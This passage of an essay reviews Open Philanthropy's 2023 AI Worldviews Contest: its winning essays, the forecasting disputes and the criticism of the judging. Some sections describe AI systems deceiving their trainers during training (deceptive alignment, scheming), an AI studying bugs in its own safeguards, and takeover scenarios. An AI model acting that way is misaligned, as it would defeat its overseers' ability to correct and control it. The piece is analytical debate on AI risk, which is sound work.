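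Carlsmith discussed both problems in the report, along with a third, that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. He replied that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do require many steps. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This check is weak, as he partly admitted, because he was already used to thinking with the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

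Nate Soares of MIRI gave the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% in his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. These multiply to 77%, which he thought was still too low, partly because of the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith also used three stages, so the number of stages doesn't explain why he got 5%. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the gap comes from the last premise, that misaligned systems, once deployed, would disempower humanity. Soares expected that an AI system with good enough reasoning could design something like self-spreading nanomachines and kill everyone before anyone could respond. Carlsmith found such stories much harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology or nearly unlimited hacking ability, and expected capabilities to improve more gradually.

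The problem of related stages also arises in other models. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examined a model in which catastrophe happens only if several layers of protection all fail. He argued that someone with no particular information about the layers should give catastrophe a higher probability than first seems right, because of how the layers are related.

### Bates's attempt to "dissolve" the risk

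In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, used Carlsmith's premises to argue instead that people had overestimated the danger because they had not properly accounted for their uncertainty about each stage. The paper won one of the contest's $25,000 third prizes.

He first surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He wrote the essay for the Future Fund's prize, so he adapted the premises to the fund's question by assuming that AGI had been invented, dropping the 2070 deadline, and adding a stage to exclude cases where people deliberately told an AI system to do something catastrophic. Multiplying the average answers gave an overall risk of 18.7%, while the same people's direct estimates averaged 23.2%. The multiple stage fallacy would produce a gap in this direction, but this one is small, perhaps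 because respondents answered both kinds of question in one sitting and could make their answers agree.

Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why humans have seen no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each stage and multiplied the answers together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. The results tend to be low because one low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can make up for it. For example, four stages at 60% give 13%. A fifth at 10% cuts that to 1.3%, and a sixth at 100% doesn't raise it.

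Bates summarised the 5,000 results using the geometric mean of odds, which came to 1.6%. This method converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds of all *n* results together, takes the *n*th root and converts that back to a probability. It gives low estimates much more influence than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, but their geometric mean of odds is about 9%.

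The choice of average became the main point of dispute. In the comments on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the headline figure should have been the ordinary mean of the probabilities, 9.7%. (With independent draws, this should equal the product of the ordinary means for each stage. That product was 18.7% in Bates's table, so Bates probably calculated those means some other way.) Ted Sanders, another entrant, pointed out that the mean is misleading in the alien case because the expected number of civilisations can be high even when there is a good chance of none, whereas a probability of catastrophe already takes the uncertainty into account. If there is an even chance that the risk is zero and an even chance that it is 20%, anyone who has to bet should use 10%.

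Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean of odds, which he said had the best record for combining different people's forecasts of complex events. An ordinary average gives too much weight to alarmed dissenters, since in a group of ten it can't fall below a tenth of any one person's estimate. Sevilla objected that Bates had treated the stages as independent. Someone who thinks alignment will be hard may well also think that a misaligned system would be hard to contain, but Bates's random draws don't account for this. Sevilla would have calculated each person's overall estimate first and then combined those estimates. Bates himself had warned that the method was "incredibly brittle" if the stages were correlated.

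An extreme example shows how much this matters. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% at each of five stages and another gives 10% at each.

| How the forecasts are combined | Keeping each person's answers together | Mixing answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean of probabilities | 30% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Mixing their answers cuts the ordinary mean by a factor of ten but hardly changes the geometric mean. Sevilla's objection therefore casts more doubt on the 9.7%, and on Bates's claim that the risk is probably below 3%, than on the 1.6%. The 1.6% is questionable because the evidence for geometric means comes from combining real people's forecasts, whereas most of Bates's 5,000 results mixed several people's answers and matched nobody's actual view. The spread of the results also reflects disagreement among 42 people, so it does not show that half of all possible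 worlds are safe.

### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

By the time the contest opened, Carlsmith had abandoned the 5% figure. In a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he said he had become more worried, especially about premises two to five, and now put the overall risk above 10%. He also worried that having so many premises had pushed his original estimate down. He gave no new numbers for the individual premises. If the first premise stayed at 65%, a total above 10% implies a risk above about 15% once APS systems are possible, which is close to the Future Fund's central estimate for AGI.

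Carlsmith explained the change more fully in an essay in May 2023, the month the contest closed. Soon after publishing the report, he had noticed that his numbers implied a 92% chance that things would be fine if people learned to build machines that outperformed them in science, strategy and persuasion. He expected to be much more frightened than that if he actually saw such machines. He concluded that the danger had seemed unreal to him because it was far away, and that he should take it seriously before the machines arrived.

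His argument rests on a rule of probability. A consistent person can expect their estimate to rise, but should never think there is more than a 50% chance that it will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. He gave the example of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If no sign appears marking the river as safe, the risk should rise to 10%, but no further. In the same way, under Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, his estimate could rise from 5% to about 8% on learning that APS systems had become possible. To expect to be more worried than that, he had to change his mind about one of the later premises.

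Fear can be a poor guide to risk. Someone with a phobia of flying, for example, should not raise their estimate of the chance of a crash just because they know they will panic on the plane. Carlsmith considered this objection and called it a judgment call, but he trusted his future self more because that self would have more evidence. His revision is hard to challenge with an essay because it relied less on a new argument about any one premise than on how he expected to react.

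Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection. In the shortened report's conclusion, which he quoted in *Shorter version of report on existential risk*, he compared advanced AI to "a second advanced species", possibly much more powerful than humans, that people do not yet understand and may not be able to control.

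## Who won, and whether the essays changed the judges' views

On September 29, 2023, Schukraft announced six winning essays from 135 submissions. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one first prize for an essay on interest rates, and Quintin Pope won the other for an essay on evolution. David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff won the second prizes, and Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won the third prizes.

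Only the interest-rate essay was about when AGI would arrive. The other five, which earned $175,000 of the $225,000, were about the risk of catastrophe. Ted Sanders, who entered an essay on timelines, had expected three winners on each question. The rules didn't promise that split, but Sanders would have liked to know beforehand if the judges were more interested in risk.

### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

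Cotra and Davidson had estimated dates from trends in computation. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, looked instead at what investors seemed to expect. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. People have little reason to save if they think AI will soon kill everyone, and less reason to save if they think it will soon make them rich, because they will have plenty later. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract savings, so real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise.

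A simple version of the standard economic model shows the size of the effect:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. *θ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If *θ* is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 20% a year adds 18 percentage points to the interest rate, and a 1% yearly risk of extinction adds one point.

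Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were far lower than that. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it. A panelist who trusted markets therefore had reason to doubt even modest credences in AGI by 2043. The three later turned their essay into an academic paper with new evidence.

The main objection is that investors who expect AI soon can't make money by correcting the interest rate. According to *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a bet on short timelines ties up an investor's money until they are either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. The sensible response is to spend more now, but one person can't spend enough to move the market. A commenter on the essay's appendix, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, similarly argued that traders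 can profit from spotting a mispriced share, but nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

Both objections are only to the claim that markets would get the interest rate right. Matthew Barnett questioned the link between AI and interest rates itself. In the comments on the winners' announcement, he suggested that news of transformative AI might make people save more, perhaps because they expected to live longer or feared missing out on enormous relative wealth. That would push interest rates down, so low rates would not show that investors expected AI to come late.

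Sanders defended the essay, arguing that people with a lot of money at stake did not expect AGI soon and that this was at least some evidence against it, even if markets had recently mispriced the chipmaker Nvidia. Sanders also looked at AI companies, whose insiders know more than ordinary investors. By Sanders's estimate, a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the value from doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion, and the companies' valuations, investment and hiring were far below that scale.

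Another commenter, Daniel Eth, thought it was already obvious that markets did not expect AGI and wondered what the judges had learned. Barnett replied that even obvious theories are worth testing precisely, though informal evidence, such as how rarely investors talked about explosive growth, had influenced him more. Of the essay's two possible conclusions, later evidence favours the one that markets were wrong. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* wrote that advisers to Open Philanthropy had earned unusually large returns by betting on faster AI progress than markets expected.

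### Evolution and sudden jumps in ability

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* replies to an argument associated with Nate Soares of MIRI. The "sharp left turn" is a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas and the methods that had kept it safe stop working. Human history looks like a precedent, because our ancestors changed slowly for millions of years and then humans became far more capable than any other animal in a very short time.

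Pope argued that this jump had a cause that does not apply to AI. Evolution shapes the brain's basic design, but most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once humans could pass substantial knowledge to their children, that learning began to accumulate. AI developers already spend most of their computation on training the model itself and comparatively little on searching for better designs, so they have no similar loss of learning to fix. Pope also considered two ways AI could still improve suddenly, and argued that people could manage the safety problems in both.

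The essay challenged MIRI's views more directly than Open Philanthropy's. Carlsmith already expected more gradual progress than Soares did. But if accumulated culture explains much of the difference between chimpanzees and humans, Davidson's comparison of the two is weaker evidence for a fast takeoff.

The commenter Max H objected that Pope had attacked a weaker version of the argument. Max H argued that the danger begins when AI reaches roughly human level, because it can then reflect on itself and deceive people. Even a small, gradual improvement at that stage might be enough. For example, an AI could get a few key insights from several hours of reading about neuroscience, psychology and computer security. It could also study the methods meant to keep it safe, including any bugs in them.

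Pope replied in the thread that the essay had considered rapid gains from sources other than ordinary training, and that both of its scenarios would probably involve AI at human level or above. Max H was not satisfied, because Pope had still not considered what an AI system might do once it understood its own safeguards. Pope has the better case on the claim in the title. If the human jump had causes that AI lacks, it is weak evidence about AI. But this removes only one reason to expect a sharp left turn, and Max H's concern about deception doesn't depend on evolution.

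### Deception, base rates and imitation

Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* was closer to Carlsmith's argument. In deceptive alignment, an AI system has unintended goals but behaves well during training so that its designers will not change it. Carlsmith had considered this possibility when estimating how hard it would be to build systems that do not seek power.

Wheaton's case depends on the order in which a model learns things. Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of text, from which it learns much about what people want, and only then train it to pursue goals. By the time it could care about the distant future and understand its own situation, it would probably already understand the goal its trainers had in mind. Training could then give it that goal directly. For deception to arise, the model would have to acquire a different long-term goal first.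 Carlsmith was not persuaded that the danger was so small. In a report on the same subject two months after the prizes, he put the chance of such scheming at about 25%, assuming developers used standard methods to train goal-directed models capable of it.

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover: Some Reference Class-Based Priors* starts from reference classes, rather than from the details of the new case as Carlsmith had. A reference class is a group of similar past cases, and its record gives an initial estimate before anyone considers those details.

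Choosing the reference class is difficult. Suppose someone counts AGI as one more major invention, and none of the last 100 caused an existential catastrophe. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1/102, or about 1%. Someone who compares AGI to a more capable species arriving among less capable ones will start with a much higher estimate. Stein-Perlman thought that even if Freitas-Groff was basically right, the essay was very weak evidence.

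Cohen's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* was about imitation learners, AIs that predict what a person would do in a given situation and then do it. Cohen argued that an AI that imitates people well should be no more likely to wipe out humanity than the people it copies. He also answered several arguments that some part of such a system might develop aims of its own and take control. He later expanded the essay with Marcus Hutter, another AI researcher.

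Carlsmith warns that almost any objective gives an AI system a reason to seek power. If Cohen is right, this warning does not apply to a good imitator, which has no such objective. But this makes AI safe overall only if developers are content with imitation. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards results, and they have strong incentives to build systems that outperform the people those systems learn from.

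### The tournament that won a separate prize

Schukraft also announced a $75,000 award, outside the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview", which placed those results above all 135 contest entries. Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it recommended two grants worth $6.3 million over three years to the institute.

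The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending the month before ChatGPT's release. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to change each other's minds. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

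The least worried contest judge put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 5%, assuming AGI by 2070. The superforecasters estimated only the risk of extinction, which is a narrower category, and did not assume that AGI would arrive. But even if they had given AGI only a 50% chance of arriving this century, their estimate assuming AGI would still have been below 1%.

The tournament's forecasts of AI progress have done badly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* used the forecasts of how much developers would spend on computation for the largest AI experiment to check another model of AI timelines. A participant in the 2025 thread gave the superforecasters' predictions as $35 million by 2024, $100 million by 2030 and $300 million by 2050. That is growth of about 19% a year until 2030 and under 6% after that. Some forecasters had reasoned that training costs had been stable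 at around $10 million for several years and that recent increases could not last.

Cotra's assumptions about spending held up well. She had forecast about $1 billion for 2025, more than three times what the superforecasters expected for 2050. Discussion in the tournament did not help much either. The experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters, but after talking, they lowered theirs by more than the superforecasters raised their own. Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, thought the experts' numbers were too low to begin with and looked "much worse" afterwards.

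Forecasters in the tournament also predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One participant in the 2025 thread said the superforecasters had given this a 1% chance of happening by 2025, but another checked the tournament's report and found the figure was at least 5%. One surprise at those odds would not prove much, but the forecasters had also underestimated spending.

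Such errors make the 0.38% estimate less credible if the superforecasters thought AI was safe because it would develop slowly. They matter less if the superforecasters had other reasons, since someone who is wrong about how fast AI will improve can still be right that people will keep control of it.

### The adversarial collaboration

When Schukraft and Favaloro launched the contest, the staff also had a separate project with people who disagreed with them. Schukraft hoped it would produce an agreed list of cruxes, showing how new developments should change their estimates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study the Forecasting Research Institute published in March 2024, closely matches this description, though it may not be the same project.

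The institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, and asked them to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The researchers expected the answer to one of the best questions to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

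The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that period. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm might happen.

### What the organisers said about their own views

In the announcement, Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays. They found some parts much more convincing than others, and sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. A different panel might reasonably have chosen different winners.

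Chris Leong, the first commenter, asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, since the list of winners suggested that it was now less worried about AI. Schukraft replied that he would not treat Open Philanthropy as having a single view. As for the judges, he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". In a later discussion about hiring, he repeated that there was no "house view" on timelines or the probability of doom, and said his team might occasionally survey senior staff to learn how their answers varied.

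His reply to Leong leaves several possibilities open. All the judges might have changed their estimates slightly, or one might have changed a lot while the others did not change theirs. The essays might also have moved judges in opposite directions. Changing judges' beliefs counted for two thirds of an essay's score, but the scores only ranked the entries against each other, so an essay could win by changing the judges' minds a little if the other essays changed them less.

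Another commenter, Shay Ben Moshe, reminded Schukraft of the three ways an essay was supposed to inform a judge, and asked whether any submission had done so, and how. Ben Moshe added that the answer would be useful even if the contest had turned out less valuable than the organisers had hoped. Schukraft did not reply in the thread.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that authors and judges had put a great deal of work into the contest, but readers outside the funder could not tell which points the judges had found useful and which they had rejected. He still stood by his published rebuttal of the interest-rate essay and could not see what the judges had valued so highly in that essay. Stein-Perlman worried that people would put the winning essays on reading lists because of Open Philanthropy's reputation, despite its caveats.

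### Whether the prizes favoured reassuring arguments

Schukraft said it was not surprising that the winners were "more skeptical of AI risks than we are", because the judges had wanted the best challenges to their worldview. This explanation makes sense if most informed critics thought Open Philanthropy worried too much. But other critics, including Soares and Yudkowsky, thought it worried too little, and strong challenges could have come from that side too.

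A commenter called Muireall listed other pieces as deserving more attention, including Hobbhahn's argument that Cotra's timelines were too long. Hobbhahn's piece did not win a prize, though later measurements supported its claims about algorithms.

In the 2025 thread, a commenter who was apparently Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of giving all the prize money to critics who argued for later AI or lower risk, "even though reality was in the opposite direction". In his view, an institution that wants to look open to criticism will reward people who tell it to go further in the direction it already leans. He thought the superforecasters might have sensed which kind of disagreement Open Philanthropy wanted to hear.

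Another participant found this unconvincing. If the superforecasters had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they should have predicted faster progress, because its staff expected AI sooner than they did. One could also argue the opposite, that a funder wants forecasters with more extreme views than its own so that it looks moderate. The evidence was also thin, since it came only from the tournament and a single contest that Open Philanthropy would not have run if the Future Fund had not collapsed. This participant had the impression that the staff "weren't excited about the resulting entries". The critic conceded that the superforecasters might have made an honest but terrible forecast.

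The complaint about events is stronger for timelines than for risk. AI has progressed much faster than the superforecasters expected, and many people have shortened their timelines. But only one of the six winning essays was about timelines, and nobody yet knows whether the other five were too optimistic about catastrophe. By late 2025, the respondent who had overseen Open Philanthropy's AI risk work until 2022 had shortened their timelines and thought transformative AI more likely than not by about 2031, but had lowered the top of their range for the risk of an AI takeover from 90% to perhaps 50%.
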